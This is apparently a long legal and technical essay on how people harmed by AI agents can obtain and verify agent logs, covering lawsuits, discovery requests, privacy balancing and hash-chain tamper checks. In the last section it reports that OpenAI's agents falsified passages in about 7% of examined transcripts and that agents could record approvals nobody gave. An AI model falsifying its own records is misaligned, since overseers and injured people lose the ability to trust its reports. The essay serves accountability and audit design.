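The ruling concerned what the public could read. The plaintiffs already had the conversations, and Judge Corley did not order OpenAI to give them anything. An injured person mainly needs to read the log, and can often do so without making it public. Companies usually hand over sensitive records under a protective order, which limits who may see them and how they may be used. The stricter test she used normally applies only when someone files the records with the court in connection with the merits of the case. A lawyer who cites her ruling to force a company to produce a log would be applying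 it beyond what it decided, though her treatment of the Stored Communications Act would help.

Both sides now rely on the conversations. In a motion to dismiss, made public in less redacted form on 7 December, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It counts more than 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. A plaintiff with only published extracts could not check those numbers or see what happened between the refusals.

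The motion also argues that OpenAI had no legal duty to warn the police. If the judge agrees, the negligence claims could fail whatever the conversations contain, and the plaintiffs might never get the internal messages about the decision.

### The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son

The estate of Suzanne Adams met a similar refusal earlier. In August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions over months of conversations. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the estate's law firm, Edelson, calls the suit the first case against OpenAI for causing a homicide.

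Soelberg had posted videos of some of his conversations online, and the estate based its complaint on them. The estate alleged that OpenAI had declined to provide the full history. The public extracts included no discussion of killing his mother or himself, so the estate could not tell whether such a conversation existed. The estate may have received more of the history since, because OpenAI is a defendant and must answer requests for evidence under California's rules.

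Soelberg's estate brought a separate lawsuit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that it largely repeated the state case, according to Kang (2026) in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

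Soelberg was the user, so his estate may be able to consent to disclosure in his place. Massachusetts' highest court held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that the Stored Communications Act allows a dead person's representatives to do this for an email account. Edelson says many families do not realise they can get a relative's chat logs. The estate of Adams, the injured person, has no account through which to ask, so it would need either the consent of her son's estate or a court order.

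### From chat histories to agent logs

A chat history contains what the user typed and what the model answered. In the Tumbler Ridge and Adams cases, that text is a large part of the alleged wrong. But an agent may cause harm through a tool call that never appears in the conversation. If the applicant asks for "all chats about my application", the employer could answer truthfully by producing the final message, "Applicant 2231 rejected", and leaving out the search of the degree register.

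According to ComplexDiscovery, no one had yet filed a motion to compel an agent's logs as of August 2026. The best-known orders on AI records concern conversations. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes one such order, for 20 million ChatGPT logs, which a New York judge upheld in January 2026. Rule 34 applies to electronically stored information of any kind, so there is no obvious reason it would exclude tool calls. The likely disputes are over who controls the logs, how burdensome they are to produce, and the data they contain about other people.

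The defendant can also ask for the injured person's AI records. In a May 2026 brief, the National Association of Attorneys General describes two federal rulings from that February. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employer wanted all the AI logs of a woman who was suing it for discrimination. She had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. The court refused because the logs reflected her preparation for the lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, a judge held that a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude about his legal strategy were not protected, partly because he had used the free consumer version on his own initiative. If an injured person asks a chatbot to analyse a log, the other side may eventually read the conversation, so it is safer to ask a lawyer first.

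### A Rule 34 request for the recruitment example

The request below is for an applicant who has sued the employer in federal court. Data about other applicants is a separate item because the employer will probably object to it, and that objection should not delay the rest. The request specifies the original files because a PDF or screenshot can lose the fields that link a tool call to its result. It also includes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The applicant could use most of the same list in a subpoena to the vendor after adjusting the definitions.

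> Under Rule 34, the plaintiff requests the records listed below that are in the defendant's possession, custody or control, including records the defendant has a right to obtain from its software vendor or any model company. "The agent" means the AI system that processed application [number], with any helper agents. Times are in the defendant's local time. The requested records are: (1) the complete log of every session on 10 January 2028 in which the agent processed the application, including all prompts, reasoning text in every form held (full, summarised or encrypted), tool calls with their arguments, results, errors, retries, blocked attempts and final outputs; (2) every search about the plaintiff that the agent sent to the degree register, and every response as the agent received it, including empty responses; (3) every message about the plaintiff that the agent sent or drafted between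 10 January and 20 May 2028, with recipients, full headers and attachments; (4) every human approval or rejection of an action in those sessions, with the person's name, the time, and the text and documents shown to that person; (5) all standing instructions, tool descriptions and permission settings in force on 10 January 2028, and every change to them from 1 December 2027 to 20 May 2028, with its author and date; (6) documents sufficient to identify the agent software and its version or build number, the exact name and version of each model called, and the settings used for each call on 10 January 2028; (7) the contracts with the vendor and any model company that govern access to these records, the retention settings in force since 10 January 2028, and documents sufficient to show when and why any requested record was deleted; and (8) for applications processed between 1 December 2027 and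 31 January 2028, documents sufficient to show each case in which the register returned no match and the outcome of that application, with applicants' names replaced by consistent codes. The plaintiff asks the defendant to produce logs in their original machine-readable format, such as JSON or a database export, with all fields, session and call numbers, timestamps at their recorded precision with the time zone, a SHA-256 hash for each file, and any key needed to interpret field names or codes. If the defendant objects to part of a request, the plaintiff asks it to state whether it is withholding records on that ground and to produce the rest.

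## Weighing the injured person's need against secrecy and privacy

In Europe and the United States, judges often have to decide whether an injured person's need for a log outweighs the holder's reasons for withholding it. Lawmakers face the same choice when they write a general rule.

### The case for access

People cannot properly contest an act they cannot reconstruct, though this is truer of some claims than others. The rejected applicant can use a certificate to prove that the accusation was false, and the staffing agency's email to prove that the employer sent it. But without the log, they can't show why the agent made the accusation, whether a recruiter could have stopped it, or whose instructions were at fault. A court usually needs some of this to decide who should pay.

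The injured person also never agreed to the risk, whereas a user accepts terms of service and a deployer can bargain for the right to export logs. IMDA's working group notes that third parties generally cannot enforce protections that businesses have agreed between themselves. Pedestrians do not agree to the risk of being hit by a car either, but a road accident usually leaves damage and witnesses. An agent's mistake may leave traces only on computers owned by the businesses that might have to pay for it.

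Those businesses have an interest in the outcome, and some have been unreliable about what records they hold. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes lawsuits over MiDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. The defence volunteered only 11 emails, and several contractors' mailboxes had been deleted, in some cases after an instruction to preserve them. In a copyright case against Meta, the company's witness testified that it could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from LibGen, a pirate library. A former employee's download logs turned up later. The plaintiffs learned of another internal database only from a link in a document they had received.

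None of this proves deliberate concealment, since large organisations do lose track of their files. But an injured person who relies on the holder's word can end up with an incomplete record whether the holder hid files or lost them.

### The demand for evidence that only the log contains

Cen and colleagues reviewed 13 cases or groups of cases about AI and older automated systems. They found the cases through their own knowledge, a casebook, news reports and legal searches, so the collection shows which arguments companies use but not how often courts refuse access. Some companies argue against the request itself, saying that a general description of the system is enough, that the developer's own tests show it works, or that a human made the decision. Others argue that disclosure would reveal secrets, expose users or cost too much.

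Together, these arguments can prevent the claimant from getting the company's records, because the company does not have to open them until the claimant justifies the request, and the claimant needs the records to justify it. The paper calls this the "privatization of proof".

Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings in which the defence sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court thought that published descriptions and validation studies gave the defence enough information. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court disagreed. TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and none of the evidence showed that the code correctly carried out the published method.

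The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a similar program whose code another court had ordered disclosed. An audit had found that FST left out some of the DNA data, a choice nobody could have detected from its documentation. All three successful requests for TrueAllele's code relied on errors that reviewers had found in comparable software. The defendants could cite those errors because somebody else had already obtained another company's code.

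The figure of 21 out of 24 does not predict outcomes for agent logs, because those were criminal cases about source code, which may be most of what a software company owns, and the log of one session reveals far less. The arguments still apply to logs, though. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), people who had been refused a study permit and visa asked for records from Chinook, a tool that lays out applications for immigration officers. The government said that Chinook only organised information. The court accepted this description, which nobody outside the government had checked, and ruled that the officer's working notes were marginally relevant at most.

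An employer whose recruiter clicked "approve" will probably argue the same way. The applicant can reply that if the employer relies on the recruiter's judgement, what the recruiter saw becomes relevant. An American judge was more sceptical of an argument like the employer's when the insurer UnitedHealth, defending a lawsuit, said that its software merely guided doctors. The judge refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether the software had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases.

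### Trade secrets, security and legal privilege

An agent's log can contain trade secrets, mainly in the vendor's standing instructions and the design of its tools. But if the agent searched a degree register for someone's name and found nothing, neither the name nor the empty result is a trade secret. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to redact some entries, not to withhold the whole log. EU law already requires a company to submit a disputed trade secret to an authority or a court.

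Another solution, which a Texas judge proposed in 2017, is to overturn the policy that relies on a secret method and leave the trade secrets intact. Houston's school district had used secret scoring software in decisions to dismiss teachers. The teachers' expert saw some of the code under a court order but still could not reproduce a score, because every teacher's score depended on everyone else's. After the ruling, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify. The judge's reasoning rests on constitutional limits on public bodies, so it would not bind a private employer. A legislature could extend it by letting a company keep its method secret only if it stops relying on the results.

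Security is also a reasonable concern. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research and agent risks, relays Google's warning that logs become targets for attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs. A log may also show how someone tricked the agent, which would help the next attacker. The holder can replace exposed passwords and fix the flaw that let the agent be tricked before it discloses anything. If the flaw has no quick fix, the court can restrict the relevant entries to lawyers and experts.

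Legal privilege, which protects confidential dealings with lawyers, rarely covers the log. Software writes the log automatically, whether or not anyone expects a lawsuit, and the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect underlying facts. The log of an agent that drafts advice for a law firm is an exception.

The holder's later analysis of the log is harder to get than the log itself. Workday withheld internal audits as privileged in Derek Mobley's case against it, and the judge asked for further argument. But in 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The applicant should request the log and the employer's investigation report separately, so that a dispute over the report does not delay the log.

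### Users' privacy and the order for 20 million conversations

Other people's privacy is a more serious objection because those people did nothing wrong and usually don't know about the lawsuit. Courts have examined this problem most fully in the publishers' copyright case against OpenAI.

The publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and the two sides settled on a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

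OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that the order invaded the privacy of millions of people outside the case. It said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claim that ChatGPT's answers copied their articles. Judge Wang considered these conversations relevant too, because conversations without the publishers' content could help to test OpenAI's defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying.

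Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that she relied on:

- the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI held;
- OpenAI would remove identifying details;
- a protective order already limited how the parties could use evidence in the case.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance. He was reviewing her decision for clear error, so he did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance. He distinguished an appeals court decision about wiretapped phone calls that OpenAI had cited, partly because ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their words to the company. That reasoning is weaker for agent logs,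 which can hold data about people who never dealt with the agent.

Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymisation would protect them. The doubt is fair, since someone who describes their job, town and illness may be identifiable without a name. But removing too much can make the chats useless as evidence. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the plaintiffs later said that OpenAI had redacted the sample so heavily that the court called it unusable.

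In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to de-identify them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. They could therefore show behaviour that later logs would not.

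In July, the publishers asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, OpenAI's complaints about the burden of searching were misleading.

The court's method in the OpenAI case is useful to someone harmed by an agent. The court allowed disclosure despite strangers' privacy interests, but reduced the intrusion by limiting the sample, the identifying details and the permitted uses. The applicant's request for one session would expose far fewer people, perhaps only a recruiter and another graduate with a similar name. The scale of disclosure in the OpenAI case is a poor argument for demanding everything an employer holds.

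### Cost, and the fear that businesses will record less

Searching an indexed log for one session takes little work. Most of the expense usually comes from checking the results for other people's data or restoring records from backups. Courts have dealt with these expenses for decades. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an employee suing for discrimination wanted emails stored on backup tapes. The judge had UBS restore five tapes first to see whether they held anything useful, and later ordered her to pay a quarter of the cost of restoring the rest. That approach is sensible when the person suing is a senior bank employee, but a junior job applicant could have to drop the case if charged even a quarter of a large bill.

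A large disclosure can also be of little use. In a discrimination case against the insurer State Farm, the first phase of disclosure yielded about 14,700 pages and confirmed that the company used nearly two dozen automated tools, but it included no data on individual claims. The complete log of one session would be more useful to most injured people than thousands of pages of manuals.

Businesses may also keep fewer records if they know that strangers may read them. Cen and colleagues' cases show how missing records can affect a claim, though they don't show that fear of disclosure caused the gaps. Canada's immigration department deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day. The judge in *Mehrara* remarked that this might not be best practice but ordered no change. In Idaho, a court ordered full access to a tool that set budgets for disabled people's care, and the claimants discovered that the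 state had never tested the tool for accuracy or bias.

A right of access could plausibly lead businesses to stop logging the contents that an injured person most needs. Businesses use logs to fix errors and detect attacks, but they can do much of this with only times and error codes. American sanctions for lost evidence would not stop them, because those sanctions don't cover records that were never made. A lawmaker who creates a right of access should therefore also require a minimum record and set a consequence for failing to keep it.

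### Cen and colleagues' test, applied to the applicant

Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges to use in disputes over evidence before trial. It has three steps.

The first step is to compare what each side has access to, including models, data, documents, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The test ends if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. If the applicant has to prove that the employer was careless, the certificate and the warning are not enough, but the log might be, so the test continues.

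This step could reward employers for keeping poor logs. If the employer never recorded the search or the result from the register, the applicant might be unable to prove carelessness even with full access to the log, and the test would end in the employer's favour. A judge could avoid this by asking what a reasonable log would have contained.

The second step weighs benefit against risk. The judge works out the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim, and uses it as a baseline. A request passes if

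requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk.

In the paper's hiring example, a woman alleges that software rejects too many people from her group. Her baseline might be the employer's prompt, an anonymised sample of real applications and a chance to run test applications. The applicant in the present case complains of a single event, so the baseline is the record of that session and the instructions that applied to it. A judge might score three possible requests as follows, using invented points.

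| Requested access | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session of 10 January | 40 | 4 | 10 | Passes, as the baseline |
| The session, plus two months of failed register searches with names coded | 60 | 5 | 12 | Passes |
| The session, plus the vendor's source code and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) | 65 | 50 | 1.3 | Fails |

The formula's advantage is that the baseline always passes this step, so the employer cannot eliminate the applicant's entitlement entirely by stressing confidentiality.

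The scoring is less convincing. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to create equivalent access independently. A leading model is very expensive to train, so its weights would get a very high score even though a rejected job applicant would learn almost nothing from them about that one application. Cen and colleagues expect a request for weights in a hiring case to fail, which suggests their measure needs work. Judges would do better to ask how much the evidence would help decide the disputed point, as Rule 26 already requires federal courts to do.

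At the third step, the company can offer a substitute for the records. The substitute must be as useful as the records for what the claimant wants to prove, and its ratio of benefit to risk must be no worse. A copy with other applicants' names replaced by codes would qualify, but the employer's summary of the session would not, because the applicant could not check it. The company can also withhold the records and let the court presume the disputed fact against it. The applicant might then win without learning what went wrong, and the agent could make the same mistake with someone else.

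Even with this test, a claimant in an American court would still need a plausible complaint before disclosure begins. The test would be most useful to an applicant who has met that requirement and faces the argument that one rejected application does not justify disclosing the log.

### Ways to give limited access

A court can choose something between full disclosure and none.

| Form of access | What it protects | What the injured person loses |
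|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Other people's data, passwords, secret instructions | Context, and the means to judge whether the holder removed too much |
| Protective order | The log's confidentiality outside the case | The freedom to publish it, warn others or use it in another case |
| Lawyers-only review | Secrets that the claimant could exploit | The chance to check the log against their own knowledge |
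| Inspection on the holder's premises | Control over copies | Time, their own tools and the privacy of their searches |
| Court-appointed expert | Secrets from both the claimant and their lawyers | Control over the questions and the analysis |
| Independent investigator | Nearly everything, if the holder sets the terms | Any direct view of the log |

A protective order restricts the applicant least, since they need to read the log but seldom need to publish it. Lawyers-only review suits a dispute between competitors such as Amazon and Perplexity, but it works badly for the applicant, because a lawyer could miss an error that the applicant might notice at once, such as the agent misspelling their name.

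Inspection can be fair or nearly worthless, depending on its terms. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's maker offered to let the defence inspect the software's code in the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance. The offer allowed only handwritten notes, required $3 million of insurance, and set an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible.

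The publishers suing OpenAI spent more than 150 hours searching its training data on machines that OpenAI had set up for them. In November 2024, according to the publishers, OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and results from one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not its file names and folder structure, so the publishers could no longer rely on it. OpenAI blamed improper use of the machines. Anyone who accepts this kind of inspection should ask for the right to take away a copy of their own work every day.

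A court-appointed expert can read the vendor's secret instructions and report whether they caused the accusation. French and German judges routinely use such experts, while American judges can appoint them but rarely do. The expert's fee may exceed the value of a small claim. An independent investigator can examine more material, but METR and Redwood worked on terms set by OpenAI and could not answer questions from other possible victims. An investigation on those terms informs the public but is a poor substitute for evidence in an individual's case.

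In the recruitment example, a mixture of safeguards would work best. The applicant would read all the entries about themselves, with other people's details removed. Their lawyer and an expert would read the vendor's general instructions under a protective order. Records of the failed searches for other applicants would have codes in place of names, which would still show whether the agent often treated a missing record as fraud.

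### A standing right in German road traffic law

Germany has given people outside a vehicle a right to some of its data. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), added in 2017, covers cars that can drive themselves while a human driver remains available to take over. Under the 2017 wording, the car must record its position and the time whenever:

- control passes between the driver and the system;
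- the system asks the driver to take over;
- the system has a technical fault.

Under Germany's rules on automated driving, if a car was involved in an accident that killed or injured someone or damaged property, its keeper (usually the owner) must arrange for third parties to receive only the data they need to bring, settle or defend a claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, but after three years if the car was in such an accident. In 2021 Germany added a separate and much longer list of data for driverless vehicles, and gave accident claimants a right to data there too. The rules have continued to develop, so a claimant would need to check the text in force at the time.

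Several features of this rule would suit agents. The keeper has to arrange the transfer even if the manufacturer stores the data, so the injured person does not have to work out who holds the record. A similar rule for agents would let the applicant write to the employer, which would then have to get the entries from the vendor. The injured person also does not have to sue first, and the required record is small enough that disclosing it reveals little about anyone's life.

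The three-year period is flawed because it can end before the deadline for claiming damages. Germany's usual time limit for these claims is also three years, but it starts at the end of the year in which the injured person learned of the claim. For an accident in January 2028, the data could be deleted in January 2031 while the claim remained open until the end of December.

The comparison also has limits. Most agents have no equivalent of a number plate, which lets people trace a car's keeper. A crash is obvious to everyone involved, so the keeper knows that the longer retention period applies. The employer in the recruitment example thinks that its agent caught a fraud, and would delete the log on schedule. For agents, the longer period should therefore start when the deployer receives a complaint. Finally, a few times and positions may settle much of a dispute about a crash by showing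 who was in control, but they would not explain a false accusation. A minimum record for agents would need to include the action, its recipient, the information it was based on, the software version and any human approval.

### The restricted use of cockpit recordings

In the United States, a federal statute (49 U.S.C. § 1154) generally stops people suing over an air crash from using disclosure to get the cockpit voice recording, or any part of the transcript that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not published. A judge can make an exception after listening to the recording in private, but must find that the published material is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is needed to make it fair. Even then, the parties can use the recording only in that case, under a protective order, and the court must keep it sealed.

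These limits exist partly because pilots work under constant recording and the industry wants them to speak freely. The limits are tolerable because an independent public body investigates the crash and publishes the relevant facts. The statute's restrictions on cockpit recordings do not apply to the flight data recorder, which stores figures such as speed and altitude.

Cockpit voice recordings are a weak analogy for an agent's reasoning text, though a company might argue that both deserve the same protection. An agent has no privacy to protect, but its text may repeat what a user said in confidence. Tool calls are closer to flight data, since they record what the system did. The biggest difference from aviation is that no body like the NTSB routinely investigates harm caused by agents. If a country copied the restrictions on cockpit recordings without creating an investigator, the injured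 person would have neither the agent's record nor an independent account of it.

A recruiter's spoken or typed comments while reviewing the agent's work are a better comparison. A court could reasonably review these comments in private first and release only the parts relevant to the approval.

### Proposals for a general rule

No single proposal has broad support. Some of these options concern access itself, while others would make the log less important.

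| Option | Who supports it | Consequence for the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Judges balance access case by case | Cen and colleagues, who want a shared test | Useful once a lawsuit is under way |
| Courts presume facts if proof is too difficult | The EU, for defective products; IMDA's group lists presumptions for further study | They may win without seeing a full log |
| "Authorised parties" can reconstruct the agent's actions | The 2026 Singapore Consensus | Depends on who gives the authorisation |
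| Affected people get their own limited view | Shi and DiFranzo, for agents; German law, for automated cars | They can learn the basic facts before suing |
| Liability without proof of fault | IMDA's group examined it without endorsing it | They need less evidence, but must still prove some defect and the harm |
| An "AI privilege" for users' conversations | Sam Altman | Access becomes harder |

Most members of IMDA's group thought courts could deal with many agent cases by adapting existing law, and some said claimants had always had trouble proving their claims. Others thought agents made this far worse, because it might be impossible to find out what went wrong. The group noted that liability without fault could spare third parties a complicated dispute over who was to blame, but some members feared it would have no clear limit. The group did not recommend a policy.

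The Singapore Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its auditability principle requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task, but does not define who those parties are. Its practical guidance tells developers to build a way for end users to inspect what the agent did for them, and gives no equivalent to people the agent harmed. If "authorised" means authorised by the company, the principle gives an injured person no new access. If a court or a statute can authorise someone, the principle would at least ensure that a usable record exists. Bengio and colleagues describe the consensus as a scientific rather than a policy document, so the decision about who can authorise access remains with lawmakers.

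Altman's proposed privilege would instead shield users' conversations with AI from disclosure. He suggested it while OpenAI was resisting an order to preserve those conversations. The case for protecting someone who asks a chatbot about an illness is decent. It is much weaker when an agent sends a warning about a third party, because the user has done more than confide in a machine. A legislature that creates such a privilege should exclude the actions an agent takes towards other people.

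The most promising rule would give affected people a standing right to a short record and let a judge control access to the rest. The deployer would have to give an affected person the log entries for the action that concerned them, and keep the full log once that person complained. The injured person would then have enough facts to write a plausible complaint, which addresses the circular demand that Cen and colleagues describe. Some people would make unfounded requests, but the deployer could ask for evidence that the agent had affected them, such as the message number or application number that the applicant already has.

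## Checking that the log is complete and unaltered

Suppose the rejected applicant obtains the employer's log and finds an entry showing that a recruiter approved the warning to the staffing agency. The employer could have inserted that entry in June, after the applicant complained, or removed an earlier entry in which the recruiter refused. Or the agent could have recorded an approval that nobody gave. The applicant therefore needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the software wrote it, whether anything is missing, and whether the entries were true when written. Cryptography is good at revealing later changes and less good at revealing gaps, but it can't show that an entry was true.

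Most agent logs don't have this protection. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels: no protection, storage that only accepts new entries, entries linked by hashes, and digitally signed entries. Of the earlier approaches they reviewed, only two protected their records cryptographically or made tampering evident.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

The hashes in the applicant's Rule 34 request come from a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a code of fixed length. The same data always give the same hash, and finding different data with that hash should be practically impossible. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes, normally written as 64 letters and digits.

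A hash chain links the entries of a log by the rule

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the entry, h_(i-1) is the hash of the chain up to the previous entry, || joins the two, and H is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy hash function makes this easy to check by hand. A two-digit number stands for each entry's text. The function joins that number to the previous hash, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. The chain starts from 00. This function offers no security, because anyone can find another entry with the same remainder.

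| Entry | Text | Number | Joined | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the degree register | 12 | 0012 | 12 |
| 2 | Register returned no match | 45 | 1245 | 81 |
| 3 | Warning sent: "faked a degree" | 31 | 8131 | 80 |
| 4 | Applicant rejected | 08 | 8008 | 54 |

Now suppose someone at the employer softens the third entry to "could not confirm degree", which has the number 37. The applicant's expert joins 81 and 37 to make 8137, divides by 97 and gets a remainder of 86. The log still shows 80, so the check fails at entry 3.

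### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

The employer can get round this check if it controls the whole chain. It first replaces 80 with 86. Entry 4 then fails because 8608 leaves 72, not 54, so the employer also replaces 54 with 72. Every check now passes. A real chain is also easy to rebuild. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a logging format, estimates that preparing and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so a chain of 10,000 entries would take about a second.

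The employer cannot change a copy of the original final hash, 54, that someone else already holds. The holder could be the vendor, an auditor or a time-stamping authority, which is a service that signs a hash together with the date. The holder does not need to see the log.

A digitally signed log still needs an outside copy, because an employer that holds the private key can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Nian and colleagues' highest level is therefore much stronger when the log holder can't access the key.

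A hash lodged with an outside party reveals only later changes to the entries it covers, so one lodged on 10 January 2028 could reveal changes that one lodged on 20 May would miss. The later hash is still useful because the employer had little reason to edit the log before it heard from the applicant. In the preservation letter, the applicant can ask the employer to export the session and send back the file's SHA-256 hash at once. The employer can hardly object on grounds of confidentiality, since nobody can read the log from its hash.

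### Checking one entry without seeing the others

To check a hash chain, the applicant needs every entry in it, and some entries may contain data about other applicants. A Merkle tree removes the need to see every entry. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root.

With the same four entries and the toy function, 12 and 45 give 81, 31 and 08 give 04, and 81 and 04 give a root of 53. Suppose the employer lodged 53 with a time-stamping authority on the day. To prove that the third entry is genuine, it discloses that entry along with 08 and 81. The applicant's expert applies the function to 31 and 08 to get 04, then to 81 and 04 to get 53, which matches the lodged root. The softened entry would give 71. In a real tree the software hashes each entry first, so the number disclosed for the neighbouring entry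 would not reveal its text.

These extra hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2 to the power of 20) needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256.

With inclusion proofs, a vendor can disclose the log entries about one applicant and keep everyone else's private, which is a good answer to the objection that the log is full of other people's data. The vendor should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone could work out a short entry such as "approved" or "rejected" by hashing both words and seeing which hash matches.

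The proof shows that an entry belongs to the log, but not that it is the only relevant one. An employer could prove that the approval is genuine while withholding the refusal that came before it. The applicant should therefore ask for every entry in the session, numbered consecutively, with a proof for each.

### What a valid chain can miss

A log can pass every hash check and still mislead.

| Problem | Why the hashes still match | Main remedy |
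|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | The chain covers only entries that reached it | A recorder between the agent and its tools; outside systems' logs |
| Someone cut off the end | Earlier hashes don't depend on later entries | Numbered entries, and the latest hash held elsewhere |
| Different people received different versions | Each version can have its own valid chain | One published hash that everyone compares |
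| The entry was false when written | The chain protects false text as well as true text | A recorder outside the agent's control; outside systems' logs |

OpenAI's agents falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts examined after the Hugging Face intrusion. A hash chain would have preserved those falsified passages, and the log would still have passed every check.

A separate recorder reduces this risk because it captures the tool call that actually ran, whatever the agent writes about it. Sharif recommends one for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, and lets less trusted agents write their own records if they declare it. But an injured person most needs an independent record when nobody has vouched for the agent. The IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another proposal, has the platform that operates the log sign each entry so that the agent can't forge entries. The platform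 could still forge them, though, and it may belong to the vendor that the applicant wants to sue.

A separate recorder also misses any action that bypasses it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) acknowledge this limit of their own recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Numbering the events doesn't reveal a missing action, because the next recorded event takes the next number. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which software it is running, but they have not built this.

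Numbers are more useful when a holder cuts the log short or discloses only part of it. Suppose the agent sent a second warning at 14:10 and the employer's copy ends at 14:05. The chain up to 14:05 is still valid, so checking it would not reveal the missing warning. Sharif's format recommends a closing entry that gives the number of entries in the session, which would show that something was missing. But the employer could write a new closing entry with a lower number, so the applicant would again need a hash that someone else holds.

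Comparing hashes can also reveal whether the holder has given different versions of the log to different people. If the employer has sent the log to a regulator, the applicant can ask the regulator for the hash of its copy and compare it with the hash of their own. If the two files should be identical but their hashes differ, the employer has to explain why.

Signed receipts help reveal messages missing from a log. In *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), the recipient of each message signs an acknowledgement, so a receipt remains even if the message is deleted from the sender's log. Many mail systems already do something similar by signing outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM. Anyone with the original email can check the signature against a key published by the sender's domain. If the employer's system signs its mail, the agency's copy is strong evidence that the employer's domain sent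 those exact words, whatever its log now shows. The agency should check the signature soon or save the key, because the domain may later remove it.

Comparing the log with the logs of outside systems is often the best check on all these problems, and it requires no cryptography. If the degree register recorded two searches on 10 January and the employer's log shows one, an entry is probably missing. If the register recorded a correctly spelt name and the employer's log shows a misspelt one, at least one of them is wrong.

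An intact log may also leave out the text the applicant needs. To protect privacy, Sharif's format bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores only their hashes. An employer could therefore hand over a complete, unaltered log that doesn't contain the text of the warning. The format lets businesses keep the text in a separate system, so the applicant should request that text too. If it is gone, the hash can still confirm a copy from elsewhere, but only if every character is the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder keeps the text encrypted but excludes reasoning text, partly because model companies' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

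In Sharif's format, a holder who must erase an entry for privacy reasons replaces it with a marker that keeps the original hash, so anyone checking the chain can accept the break. A holder could misuse this to remove an awkward entry. If the entry was about the applicant, they will know whether they asked for its deletion.

### What the 2026 designs tested and what they cost

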